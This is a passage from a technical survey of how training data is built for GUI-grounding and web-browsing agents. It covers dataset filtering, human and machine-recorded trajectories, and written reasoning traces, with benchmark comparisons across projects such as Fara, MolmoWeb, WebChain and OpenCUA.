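| ScreenRef | 93.9% | 62.4% | 64.9% |

GroundCUA raised the score by 8.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 0.2 points on ScreenSpot-v2, which includes web pages. Feizi and colleagues also report that their models fall behind others on web screens. A web agent therefore needs examples from web pages, even if those examples are less carefully labelled.

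DeskForge also helped more on desktop screens than on web pages. Fine-tuning on its 200,000 examples raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on ScreenSpot-v2 by 14.4 points for desktop screens and 6.4 points for web pages. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model's score rose from 30.2% to 41.7%. All four models that Gurbuz and colleagues fine-tuned improved on all five outside benchmarks, though InternVL3.5-8B gained only 1.5 points on average.

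DeskForge also tests whether better pointing helps with whole tasks. A fixed planning model chose each action and described the target, and the model being tested only had to find it. Across 119 tasks on simulated websites, fine-tuning raised the number completed from 31 to 50 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 5 to 40 for Gemma4-E4B, which could barely point before training. These gains are much larger than the few points that Shi and colleagues found when they swapped in a better grounding model on OSWorld and AndroidWorld. The likely reason is that the models in the DeskForge test started out weaker, so missed clicks caused more of their failures. This explanation also fits the results of Xie, Deng and colleagues, who report that OSWorld success rose from 5% to 27% when a Jedi model did the pointing for a general-purpose model.

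### Wrong and ambiguous examples

Open datasets contain many bad examples. Awadallah and colleagues took grounding data for Fara-1.5 from Jedi, GroundCUA and Click100k, and found that in some parts of Jedi, 7 out of 10 labelled points missed the element described. They used GPT-5.2 to filter the examples with four tests.

| Test | Question | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Does exactly one element fit the description? | A table cell that displays "a specific metric value", in a table with other such cells |
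| Relevance | Does the screenshot show the interface in question? | "Add a slide after this one", with a screenshot of an email inbox |
| Clarity | Does the wording make plain which element it means? | "Use the control for this part" |
| Accuracy | Is the labelled point on the described element? | The handle at the top of a text box reading "Ferry ride", with the point somewhere else |

Awadallah and colleagues give real examples only for uniqueness and accuracy, so the examples in the other two rows are illustrations. Uniqueness and clarity overlap, but a clear description can still fit several elements, as "Add to cart" does on a page that lists twenty products.

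A wrong point trains the model to click the wrong place, while an ambiguous description trains it to guess. If twenty cells fit the description equally well, the best the model can do is give each a probability of 1/20, so its loss stays near −log(1/20) = 3.0 unless it memorises the example.

Xie, Deng and colleagues checked their data by running an existing agent, UI-TARS-72B, on noisy examples from older datasets and keeping those where its answer matched the label. This method is simple, but it discards correct examples that are too hard for UI-TARS-72B, and these may be the most useful.

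Xie, Tian and colleagues filter the examples in ScreenRef by comparing each box from the page's code with the boxes that a separate program detects in the image. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and discard the example if the result is below 0.5. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels, a sideways shift of 10 pixels gives 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60, while a shift of 15 pixels gives 1,000 / 2,200 = 0.45, so only the second example is discarded. Another model then judges whether the instruction matches the element.

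About half of ScreenRef comes from tutorial videos, which have no page code to check against. For these examples, one model estimates the element's position and its own confidence. If the confidence is below 0.95, a stronger model makes another estimate, and the developers discard the example if that model's confidence is also low.

All these filters rely on models, which can miss the same errors. Gurbuz and colleagues also had people check a random sample of DeskForge, and the checkers judged 97.8% of the instructions sound.

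### Naming the goal or naming the element

An instruction can name an element, as in "click on plus", or a goal, as in "increase the quantity by one". Awadallah and colleagues found that training on goals carried over better to whole tasks than training on named elements. In their examples, the model receives the goal, writes that it needs to click on the plus icon, and then outputs the click. They don't report how large the benefit was.

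The finding is plausible because people rarely tell an agent which button to press. A user asks for three tickets, and the agent has to work out that it should click the plus icon. An example that starts from the goal trains the model to connect the goal to the icon, and it has the same form as a step in a recorded task. The instruction "Click on plus" trains the model only to find the icon.

The instructions in GroundCUA identify elements in different ways. Some describe the element, such as a magnifying-glass icon next to the search bar. Some state its function, such as "Open a new tab" for a button marked "+". Others give only its position, such as the icon between "Undo" and "Redo".

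On UI-Vision, a desktop benchmark with similar categories, Xie, Tian and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 25.0% when elements were given basic descriptions, 27.9% when they were described by function and 1.2% when they were described by position. Only the positional descriptions made elements harder to find. Their GroundGUI-8B, which started from Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 46.3%, 43.5% and 26.3%. Some of this gain may be due to familiarity, because part of its training data came from GroundCUA, which covers many of the same applications as UI-Vision.

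### Instructions from real users

Language models write most training instructions, and people talk differently from the way those instructions are written. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people at a US university for 40-minute sessions. The participants got open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, and told a human assistant aloud what to do in the browser. The resulting benchmark has 1,885 instructions from 107 tasks on 66 websites. A model receives an instruction and the screenshot, and must click the element the user meant.

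Many of the instructions make sense only in context. "Select the cheapest one" requires comparing prices, and "click the last item" can refer to something the user looked at earlier. Grounding models working alone completed no tasks. The best, UGround-V1, got 47.7% of the steps right, and the others got between 26.6% and 32.8%. They often failed even on instructions that needed no context, such as "click the first one".

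Ye and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- **Rewriting the instruction.** GPT-4o turned the user's words into a direct description for UGround-V1. When a user asked for the first link that was not an advertisement, GPT-4o gave the link's title, and UGround-V1 found it. This raised step accuracy to 66.4% and completed 10.3% of tasks.
- **Training on real users.** They fine-tuned UGround-V1 on nine participants and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with different splits. Step accuracy rose to 65.7%, but the model completed only 3.6% of tasks. This version also received the last ten actions as text, which may account for part of the gain.

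Combining the two gave 71.0% accuracy on steps, but task success was still 10.3%. The task scores understate the models' ability, because a task averages almost 18 instructions and a single miss fails it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test suggests that training on real users' wording helps a grounding model understand single requests, and that longer tasks also require it to keep track of earlier steps.

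### When the element is not there

Ordinary grounding examples always have a correct place to click, so they don't teach a model to decline. Suppose an agent tries to open the Firefox browser on a screen that shows only the email program Thunderbird. It should report that Firefox isn't there, but a model that always clicks will probably open Thunderbird. Negative examples pair a screenshot with an instruction whose target isn't on the screen, and the correct output is to decline.

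Xie, Deng and colleagues made 2.6 million negative examples for Jedi by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. Their model, Jedi-7B, still declined only 4 (7.4%) of the 54 OSWorld-G items that have no valid target. OS-Atlas-7B declined the same number, although its dataset has no negative examples. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-32B declined none.

With random pairing, the unrelated screenshot may contain a valid target. Most pages have a search box, for example, so "click the search box" will often have a correct answer. Awadallah and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 remove the Jedi examples in which the instruction could be carried out. Xie, Tian and colleagues ran a similar check on ScreenRef's negative examples. GroundGUI-8B declined on 22.2% of the OSWorld-G items (12 of 54), which is better, but it still clicked on something in the other 42.

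Random pairs are probably also too easy. A model can learn to decline a spreadsheet instruction on a map page without learning to tell Firefox from Thunderbird. Training examples with easily confused elements like these would be more useful, since wrong clicks tend to land on other elements.

When an element is not on the screen, a web agent has more options than a grounding model because it can scroll down the page or open a closed menu to look for it. Awadallah and colleagues analysed errors in attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks and found that Fara-1.5 aimed at something that was not on the screen in at most 0.9% of the attempts that contained errors, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.4. In 31% to 47% of these attempts, Fara-1.5 chose the right element but missed it.

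## Recording web tasks as training data

A grounding example teaches a model to find one element. To learn a whole task, such as booking a table, the model needs trajectories, which also show the order of the steps. The web has a lot of text and images but very few records of what people click, so developers have to produce trajectories. They write tasks, have a person or a program carry them out in a browser, and discard the attempts that fail.

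### Writing the tasks

A language model can easily write thousands of tasks, but many of them will be impossible. For example, a task may require sorting hotels by user reviews on a site that has no such option. To build *WebChain*, a large open set of human recordings, Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) first listed each site's services, filters and dependencies, such as a "model" menu that stays empty until the user picks a brand. A language model then wrote tasks using only the listed features.

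Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) found in *Fara-7B*, the report on the predecessor of Fara-1.5, that without such rules up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible or could not be checked, such as making a phone call or booking a flight with no destination. The team therefore kept only tasks that were useful, unambiguous, checkable and possible without a login.

A model can also explore a site first and settle on the task as it goes. In *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o starts from a homepage, proposes a vague task and takes a first action. After each further action, it revises the task to fit what it has found. In their example, looking for the day's deals on Amazon turns into buying a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off. At the end, the model summarises the whole history as one instruction. The product in the task is sure to exist, because the agent has already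 found it. However, the agent may wander, and Pahuja and colleagues report attempts in which it browses products with no sign of intending to buy.

About 67% of Fara-7B's training tasks came from this kind of exploration. Another 28% came from pages chosen to teach a particular skill, such as film pages for booking cinema tickets. The tasks from exploration were usually simpler.

Gupta and colleagues varied the wording of MolmoWeb's tasks as well as their content. One task has four steps: go to the website of Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, search for coffee, filter for the Lavazza brand and for pickup, and open the most relevant product. A language model rewrote these steps as three instructions with different amounts of detail. The shortest is "Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens.com". During training, they pick one of the four versions at random, with a slightly higher chance of picking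 the shortest. The same recording can therefore teach the model to follow detailed directions or to work from only a goal.

A language model wrote some of MolmoWeb's training tasks for sites in the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks. It was given the benchmarks' own tasks and told to write similar ones without simply paraphrasing them. Part of the training data therefore comes from the test sites, so MolmoWeb's scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well it handles unseen websites.

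### Recording people

WebChain has 31,725 human trajectories from 428 web domains. As an annotator works, a recording tool saves the page's code before and after each action, the action itself, and the position and bounding box of the element acted on. An average task takes ten steps and just over a minute.

Gupta and colleagues recorded 36,000 human trajectories with a Chrome extension. Workers saw each task next to the page as a list of subtasks and ticked off each one. Capturing the right screenshot was harder than capturing the clicks. If a worker clicked before the page had loaded, the recording could lack a screenshot of what the worker was looking at. Gupta and colleagues therefore told workers to wait after every action, and a reviewer checked each recording.

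A program also used the ticks to cut each recording at the subtask boundaries. This produced 116,000 short segments that each show one skill, such as filling in a form or applying filters. Because a segment starts where the previous one ended, it resembles a user's follow-up request.

Neither tool records what the person was thinking, so a language model has to write the reasons afterwards.

Machine recording of web tasks isn't always cheaper than human recording, which developers often describe as slow and expensive. Pahuja and colleagues put the cost at $0.85 per trajectory for Mind2Web, which people recorded, and $0.28 per successful trajectory of their own, but Awadallah and colleagues report about $1 per verified Fara-7B trajectory. The main advantage of machine recording is that it runs in parallel. Pahuja and colleagues made about 175,000 attempts in 50 hours with 60 processes. Each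 attempt took about a minute of browser time, close to the human pace in WebChain, whose tasks add up to some 570 hours of browsing, not counting training and review.

### Recording a language model

The largest part of MolmoWeb's data, 70,000 trajectories, comes from a single Gemini 3 Flash agent that reads the accessibility tree. Another language model then judges each attempt, and Gupta and colleagues keep only those it labels successful.

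A team of models can do somewhat better than one. For another 35,000 trajectories, Gupta and colleagues divided the work among three roles:

1. The planner sets the next subgoal, such as entering the departure city.
2. The operator, a Gemini agent that reads the tree, takes one browser action at a time towards it.
3. The verifier looks at the last five screenshots and judges whether the operator has reached the subgoal.

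The planner sets a new subgoal when the operator reaches the current one or fails to reach it within five steps. The team completed 78.5% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 74.4% for a Gemini agent working alone.

Fara-7B's training data came from two agents. The Orchestrator plans and supervises, and the WebSurfer operates the browser. After every action, the Orchestrator records whether the action worked, whether the WebSurfer is stuck in a loop, whether the task is complete, and what to do next. When it detects a loop, it makes a new plan.

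Gupta and colleagues also made 16,000 trajectories in which no model chose the actions. A program maps 500 popular sites by following links from each homepage to a depth of four, with a language model picking a varied set of links on each page. Any path through the resulting graph can be recorded. A script replays the path by finding each link in the accessibility tree, scrolling until it is visible and clicking it. A language model then writes an instruction that fits the path. For a path from a museum's homepage to its visitor page, the instruction could be "Find the museum's opening hours".

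These replays take few resources to produce, and a program can check them by comparing page addresses. However, they only teach the model to scroll and follow links, and they make up just 2% of MolmoWeb's training mixture.

### One Fara-1.5 trajectory from proposal to acceptance

For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues replaced the pair of agents with a single agent, the solver, which runs on GPT-5.4. The solver's success rate on Online-Mind2Web was 83%, compared with 67% for the earlier system. The model changed at the same time, so the gain may not come from using one agent instead of two.

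One published example task, for the property site Movoto, is "new listings near miami beach with pool maybe condo or house". The task and its labels are real, but the later steps here only illustrate how the pipeline would handle it.

**Proposal.** A model has already explored Movoto and written a summary of the site. A program then samples properties for the new task. In this case, it picks the second of six levels of complexity, the clipped wording of someone typing on a phone, and a user with a preference to express. It also samples whether the task should be possible. A language model then picks a plausible goal and type of user and writes the task. The program tracks how often each property has come up to keep the whole set varied.

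The first filter starts with a simple check that removes obvious failures, such as a refusal by the language model. A judge then rates whether the task describes something real with a clear goal. Vague tasks can pass if they are realistic, because real users are often vague.

**Solving.** The solver opens Movoto and starts searching. The task doesn't specify whether the user wants a condo or a house, so the solver can ask. One model checks the question, allowing those about preferences, filters and sorting, and another answers as the user. If the solver had asked for details to register an account, the pipeline would have stopped and dropped the trajectory, because registering would create a real account on a live site. When the solver reports that it has finished, the simulated user either accepts the result or adds a request, such as comparing two of the listings.

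To check an attempt for correctness, a judge writes a list of criteria for the task and scores the attempt against it, step by step. The attempt passes if it scores at least 0.8. Suppose the criteria are worth ten points: three for the right area, three for the pool, two for showing new listings and two for reporting them accurately. An attempt that misses only the pool scores 0.7 and fails, while one that misses only the new listings scores 0.8 and passes.

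**Efficiency.** Another judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates the attempt from 1 to 5, and the rating must be at least 4. A student trained on wasteful trajectories would learn to waste steps too, making tasks slower and more expensive.

**Critical points.** A third check rejects trajectories in which the solver went ahead at a point where it needed the user's permission.

A trajectory enters the training data only if it passes all three final checks. By May 2026 this pipeline and its predecessor had produced 1.57 million steps.

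The correctness check scores the steps rather than the final result, so it probably accepts some failed trajectories. On WebTailBench v1.5, a benchmark of less common web tasks, the solver passed a similar check of its steps on 79.6% of tasks but reached the correct final state on only 57.4%. At least 22% of its attempts therefore passed the step check without reaching the correct final state. Many training tasks are easier than these, so failures are probably less common among the accepted trajectories.

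### Shortcuts that the student cannot copy

On many sites, the address of a results page contains the search itself, so a strong model that knows the format can write an address that includes the area, price range and filters, and open the results in one action. Awadallah and colleagues forbid the Fara-1.5 solver from doing this. Smaller models find such addresses harder to write, and the recording would contain none of the clicking and typing that the student is supposed to learn. The ban probably also helps on unfamiliar sites, because filter menus vary less from site to site than address formats do.

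For the same reason, they gave the solver nearly the same actions as the student and used one agent instead of two. A student trained on the work of an agent and its supervisor would have to act without the supervisor.

MolmoWeb's teacher, a Gemini agent, can read a page's accessibility tree, while the student works from screenshots. With a limit of 100 steps, the teacher completed 85.6% of WebVoyager tasks and MolmoWeb-8B completed 78.2%. The gap was wider on DeepShop, a benchmark of shopping tasks, where they completed 55.3% and 42.3%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to the student's smaller size and to the extra work of locating elements and reading text in an image. Fara-1.5's teacher acts through the same interface as its students, but the largest student still trails it by 11 points on Online-Mind2Web.

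### What the filters remove

Most attempts at difficult tasks are left out of the training set. Awadallah and colleagues report how many Fara-7B attempts were kept for each kind of task. ClueWeb22 and Tranco are public collections of web addresses. ClueWeb22 has fewer corporate landing pages than Tranco, and there is little to do on such pages.

| Kind of task | Stopped by an error | Judged successful | Average actions when successful | Used in training |
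|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring ClueWeb22 pages | 54% | 43% | 5 | 80,800 |
| Exploring Tranco pages | 79% | 16% | 6 | 20,700 |
| Buying one item | 75% | 9% | 10 | 3,600 |
| Booking flights | 84% | 3% | 21 | 1,700 |
| Restaurant bookings and orders | 63% | 31% | 23 | 4,400 |
| Booking hotels | 79% | 13% | 28 | 3,600 |
| Shopping lists of 3 to 7 items | 64% | 21% | 51 | 1,700 |

Filtering therefore changes the mix of tasks in the data as well as its quality. Short, explored tasks dominate the Fara-7B data, while flight tasks, which users are likely to ask for, make up about 1%.

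Long trajectories also need closer checking. Up to 25% of the completed shopping-list attempts looped more than three times in a row, and Awadallah and colleagues removed them. For single items, the figure was 7.5%.

Pahuja and colleagues kept 94,000 of their 175,000 attempts, a much higher share than for most of the tasks in the table, partly because the instruction describes what the agent actually did. When they trained a model on 40,000 of these trajectories, they dropped those with more than two scrolls, about a quarter of the total, to keep the model from learning to scroll too much.

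Discarding every failure wastes a lot of correct work. An agent that enters the right city and dates and then clicks the wrong button has still shown how to fill in a form. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, keep the useful beginning of such attempts. A language model splits the task *d* into *n* constraints, each with a required value *v*ᵢ. After each step, a judge *f* reads the value of each constraint *c*ᵢ from the page *o*, and the score is

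CSR(*o*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*c*ᵢ | *o*, *d*) = *v*ᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. The program keeps the steps up to the first point at which the score reaches its highest value.

Suppose the task is to find a hotel in Paris from August 2 to August 3, which gives three constraints. The agent enters Paris at step 2, for a score of 1/3, and picks the first date at step 4, for a score of 2/3. At step 5 it opens an unrelated offer, the score drops to 0, and the agent never recovers. The program keeps steps 1 to 4.

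If the agent declares the task finished too early, a language model rewrites the task to match what the agent achieved. For example, one agent had to find a Hilton hotel in New Orleans for three people on February 8, but got only the city and date right. The model changed the task to searching for hotels in New Orleans on February 8. The model also rewrites the agent's final reasoning to match the new task.

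Of 150,000 attempts, only about 16,000 succeeded completely, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning. These supplied 300,000 training steps. Because judges make mistakes, Logeswaran and colleagues used two different models as judges and kept only the examples that both accepted. On 120 travel-booking tasks, their 24-billion-parameter student model did better than its 405-billion-parameter teacher.

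### The main datasets

The table compares the main sets of recordings. Dashes mark what the papers leave open.

| Dataset | Trajectories | Steps | Websites | Who did the tasks | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 17,000 | 137 | people | yes |
| WebChain | 31,725 | 318,000 | 428 | people | yes |
| MolmoWebMix, human | 36,000 | 623,000 | 1,100 | people | yes |
| MolmoWebMix, single agent | 70,000 | 793,000 | 1,300 | Gemini, from the tree | yes |
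| MolmoWebMix, team | 35,000 | 438,000 | 1,100 | planner, operator and verifier | yes |
| MolmoWebMix, link paths | 16,000 | 151,000 | 833 | a script | yes |
| Explorer | 94,000 | 720,000 | 49,000 addresses | GPT-4o | – |
| Fara-7B | 145,000 | 1.0 million | – | Orchestrator and WebSurfer | no |
| Fara-1.5 | – | 1.6 million | hundreds | mainly GPT-5.4 | model only |
| BrowserForge | 203,238 | 1.8 million | 203,238 | a multimodal model | – |

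Gupta and colleagues count 278,500 trajectories in MolmoWebMix, MolmoWeb's full training set. This count includes the 116,000 segments cut from the human recordings. Without them, the total is 162,500.

BrowserForge (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has one trajectory per website. Its figures are for the collection before filtering, which kept only about 30% of the steps.

### Human and machine recordings compared

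Gupta and colleagues tested whether recordings of people or of machines make better training data. They collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from the agent that reads the accessibility tree, using the same task instructions for both. They trained a model on each set, together with the same exercises in pointing and reading screenshots. In a separate test, they trained on all the human recordings they had at the time, on all the machine recordings, and on both together.

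| Training trajectories | Number | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, human | 2,700 | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Same tasks, machine | 2,700 | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |
| All human | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% | – |
| All machine | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% | – |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% | – |

Machine recordings gave better results than human recordings of the same tasks on all three benchmarks, and almost doubled the score on Online-Mind2Web. Adding 28,000 human recordings to the machine ones made almost no difference.

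Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on matched tasks. People explore, especially on unfamiliar sites, so their recordings are longer and contain detours that a student model imitates. The agent has the accessibility tree, which contains information that may not be obvious on the screen, so it can go more directly to its goal and behave more consistently.

They offer further reasons why adding human data helped so little. There was less of it, and its tasks differed more from those in the benchmarks. The human data also included actions that the model found hard to learn, such as dragging and scrolling inside one part of a page. People also scroll by varying amounts, while the agent always scrolls by one full screen. The model may have struggled to combine the two styles of browsing. After training on human data alone, it scrolled both the whole page and parts of it, but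 after training on the mixture it almost always scrolled the whole page.

The experiment on matched tasks is the stronger evidence because it rules out differences in the number and choice of tasks. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the actions, because the agent wrote its thoughts as it worked, whereas a language model added thoughts to the human recordings later. Gupta and colleagues list the style and quality of these added thoughts among the possible causes of the gap, so better thoughts might close part of it.

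The choice of tasks also seems to matter a lot. Training on the 28,000 human recordings led to a WebVoyager score almost eight points lower than training on the 2,700 recordings of matched tasks, though a higher score on Online-Mind2Web. More data of the same quality shouldn't lower a score that much, so the larger set probably had fewer tasks like those in WebVoyager.

Gupta and colleagues still drew 23% of the final training mixture from human recordings and the segments cut from them.

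### Logins and bot checks

Fan and colleagues give a different reason for using human data. They argue that automated collection fails on sites that detect bots, use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) or require a personal login. It therefore misses valuable tasks that people can record, such as banking and paying for an order.

Automated pipelines largely avoid logins and binding actions on real sites. Explorer's agents stop when they meet a CAPTCHA, a login or a payment request, and Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data from sites with logins. Fara-7B's training data stops before the point where a purchase would become binding. The Fara-1.5 solver is not allowed to log in, pay or send messages on real sites.

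Better browser infrastructure can recover many of the trajectories lost to bot detection, but not those for tasks that require a bank account. Awadallah and colleagues ran some Fara-7B tasks through Browserbase, a service that hosts browsers and reduces blocking by websites. The share of successful attempts rose from 9% to 35% for buying one item and from 3% to 11% for flights.

Fan and colleagues found that a model improved as they trained it on more WebChain steps, from 4,000 to 20,000 to 150,000. They measured this on single steps from held-out WebChain recordings and didn't train on machine recordings of the same tasks, so their experiments don't show that human recordings train better agents. They also don't report how many of their trajectories include a login.

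The comparison by Gupta and colleagues also leaves the question of logins open, because their instructions for writing tasks ruled out logins and personal information, and so the matched recordings could hardly show what people add on such tasks. The two findings are compatible. Machine recordings are probably the better choice for tasks that an agent can finish on the open web, and human recordings may still be worth their cost for the rest.

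Recordings of people's logged-in sessions raise a privacy problem because the screenshots can show names, addresses and account details. Fan and colleagues redact and review their data before release. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues avoid the problem by building simulated sites with invented users, where an agent can send an email or confirm a booking without affecting real people.

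## Writing the reasoning into the recordings

The thoughts in a recording, also called reasoning traces, show the model how to get from a page to an action. One of MolmoWeb's example tasks is to find a birria taco recipe that takes under three hours. Before the last click, the trace records that the third recipe takes 2 hours 45 minutes and that the agent will open it. The agent then clicks at (21.5, 96.8). Without the trace, the example would show only that this click followed this page, and the model would have to work out the link to the cooking time.

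Let *x*ₜ stand for everything in the model's input at step *t*, *r*ₜ for the trace and *a*ₜ for the action. The training loss for the step then splits into two parts:

−log π(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) = −log π(*r*ₜ | *x*ₜ) − log π(*a*ₜ | *r*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

The first part trains the model to write the reason, and the second trains it to act on that reason. If the trace already names the third recipe, the second part trains little more than grounding, and the model has to learn to choose the recipe from the first part. A trace with a poor reason can therefore teach poor decisions even when the recorded action is correct.

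### Traces written during the task

When a language model performs the task, it can write the traces as it works. In an example from Awadallah and colleagues, an agent booking a hotel for November 24 to 28 writes that the calendar is now visible and that it will click the check-in date first.

Gupta and colleagues built MolmoWeb's team of planner, operator and verifier partly to get better thoughts. At each step, the program adds the current subgoal, the steps completed so far and the reasoning of the planner and verifier to the operator's prompt. The operator's thoughts can then refer to the plan as well as to the page.

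A teacher that reads the accessibility tree can write traces that a screenshot agent cannot use. For example, a thought might mention "button 11" when that number doesn't appear on the screen. Gupta and colleagues removed such references from their questions about screenshots.

### Traces written afterwards

For human recordings, a vision-language model adds the reasoning afterward. For WebChain, Fan and colleagues gave a model the goal, the earlier steps and the current screen, and prompted it to write out the reasoning behind the recorded action. In their example, the goal is a television for $300. The resulting trace includes the observations that the brand filter is already set and a price filter is now visible, followed by the next step, which is to click the price filter and enter the limit.

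This technique is called ActRe because it reverses ReAct, the usual pattern in which a model reasons and then acts. The weakness of ActRe is that the model sees the recorded action before writing the reason, so it can produce a plausible reason for any click, even one that nothing on the screen justified.

ByteDance tried to correct for this in a second stage when training UI-TARS, a screenshot agent it released in January 2025. After writing traces with ActRe, it had an early version of the model produce several pairs of thought and action for a step, without access to the recorded action, and kept a thought whose action matched the recording. If the recorded click is on the price filter, for example, a thought about sorting by popularity would be discarded because it would lead to a different click. A thought that passes has at least led a model to the right action from the information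 the agent will have.

### How OpenCUA writes its traces

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer pipeline for 22,625 human recordings of computer tasks, which average 18.6 steps. The recordings cover Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and include about 190 websites. Before writing any traces, the program chooses a screenshot for each action. The frame at the moment of a click would often show the mouse pointer already on the button, revealing where to click. The program therefore goes back to before the pointer started moving and takes the last frame that looks different.

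Claude 3.7 Sonnet then plays three roles:

1. The reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action. If the action was wrong or redundant, it writes down why. If the action was correct, it describes what changed on the screen.
2. The generator writes the trace. It receives the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the recorded action. A red marker shows where the person clicked, and an enlarged crop shows the area around it.
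3. The summarizer rewrites vague goals to fit what the person did, and scores each recording for alignment with the goal, efficiency and difficulty.

The reflector also checks the generator's work, including whether the action described in the text agrees with the screenshot and the recorded command.

This design lets the pipeline use recordings that contain mistakes, whereas earlier projects asked annotators for flawless ones. Suppose the task is to insert a table with five rows and two columns, and the person first inserts one with two rows and five columns. Training skips the wrong step, so the model doesn't learn to imitate it. But the step stays in the history, and the next trace can include the observation that the table has the wrong shape and the decision to undo it. This gives the model an example of recovering from an error, which a flawless recording lacks.

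### Three levels of detail

OpenCUA's traces come in three formats. The shortest, L1, is a one-sentence description of the action. L2 adds a thought before that description, with a review of the last step, a reminder of earlier ones and a plan for what comes next. L3 adds a description of the screen before the thought. Wang and colleagues tested the formats on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

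| What they varied | Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the traces | short thoughts, as in an earlier agent | 11.5% |
| | long thoughts with reflection | 15.3% |
| Formats used in training | L2 only | 13.1% |
| | L1, L2 and L3 mixed | 18.5% |
| Format the trained agent writes | L1 | 16.9% |
| | L2 | 18.5% |
| | L3 | 17.6% |

Each group of rows is a separate experiment, and the first used less training data than the others. The agent trained on long thoughts with reflection had a task success rate 3.8 points higher than the one trained on short thoughts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at correcting itself, though they measured only task success.

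Mixing the formats had the largest effect, 5.4 points. L1 gives the model practice in connecting a plain description of an action to the action itself, while L2 and L3 add the steps that lead up to it. Changing what the trained agent writes affected the score too little to mean much. The 1.6-point difference is about six of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and repeated runs of another OpenCUA model of this size differed by that much.

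A model trained on about 27,000 recordings without any traces completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The full recipe reached 18.5% with the same number of recordings, but it also changes how the model receives its history and adds general training data, so the traces don't account for the whole difference.

L3 descriptions often include parts of the screen that are irrelevant to the task, and Wang and colleagues found that these details can mislead the agent. They finished training their largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, on traces condensed to the most useful content, especially the reflections. The model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the best result for an open model at the time, though the newer Qwen-CUA scores far higher.

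### OpenCUA inside and outside its training domains

Wang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on recordings from different operating systems. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings raised its average score on three benchmarks by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS recordings raised it by 125%, though both are relative gains on low starting scores.

Models did best on the systems they had trained on. Ubuntu recordings gave better results on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, while Windows and macOS recordings gave better results on WindowsAgentArena and held-out OpenCUA tasks. The gap was narrower on WindowsAgentArena, which shares some programs with OSWorld, so knowledge of a program probably carries over from one system to another.

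Recordings from other systems still seem to help. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks, and adding 17,000 Windows and macOS recordings and another 3,000 from Ubuntu raised this to 18.5%. The extra Ubuntu recordings must account for some of this gain. All of these models trained with traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether traces help a model transfer what it has learned.

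### What traces add for web agents

Fan and colleagues measured the value of traces on single steps from held-out WebChain recordings. They trained their models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on the recorded steps. The reward for a step was

*r* = α *r*(type) + (1 − α) *r*(content)

where the first term is 1 if the model chose the right kind of action, such as a click. The second is 1 if the click landed in the recorded element's box, or if the typed text contained the recorded text.

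Some models had extra training before this stage. One kind was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 steps with synthetic traces. The other was practice in pointing at elements.

| Training before the final stage | WebChain steps correct, 3B | Average on public benchmarks, 3B | Average on public benchmarks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.3% | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| traces | 62.9% | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| pointing practice | 63.2% | – | – |
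| both | 65.8% | 77.3 | 81.4 |

Traces added 2.6 points on WebChain steps and pointing practice added 2.9. Together they added 5.5, the sum of the two gains, which suggests that the model learns different things from each. Traces helped by a similar amount on the public benchmarks, which cover phone, desktop and web screens. The gain is modest, but 5,000 steps is a small set compared with the 150,000 that Fan and colleagues used in the final stage of their largest run.

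Step accuracy is a weak guide to how many tasks an agent can finish. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model without OpenCUA's training, chose the right action on 64.8% of steps in OpenCUA's held-out recordings but completed only 3.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. OpenCUA's model of the same size scored 79.1% on the steps and completed 34.8% of the tasks. Fan and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much their traces would help an agent on a live site.

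Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, measured task completion. They recorded Gemini 3 Pro doing tasks on self-hosted sites from the WebArena benchmark, including a shop and a forum. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the successful recordings and tested it on other tasks on the same sites. The fine-tuned model receives the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot.

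| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 31.0% |
| full traces | 41.5% |
| no traces | 33.6% |
| traces cut off at 500 characters | 31.0% |
| traces cut off at 250 characters | 26.8% |

Training on the actions alone gained only 2.6 points, while training on the same actions with their traces gained 10.5. The difference is 30 of the 381 test tasks. Part of it may arise at test time, because a student trained without traces learns to act without writing any reasoning first.

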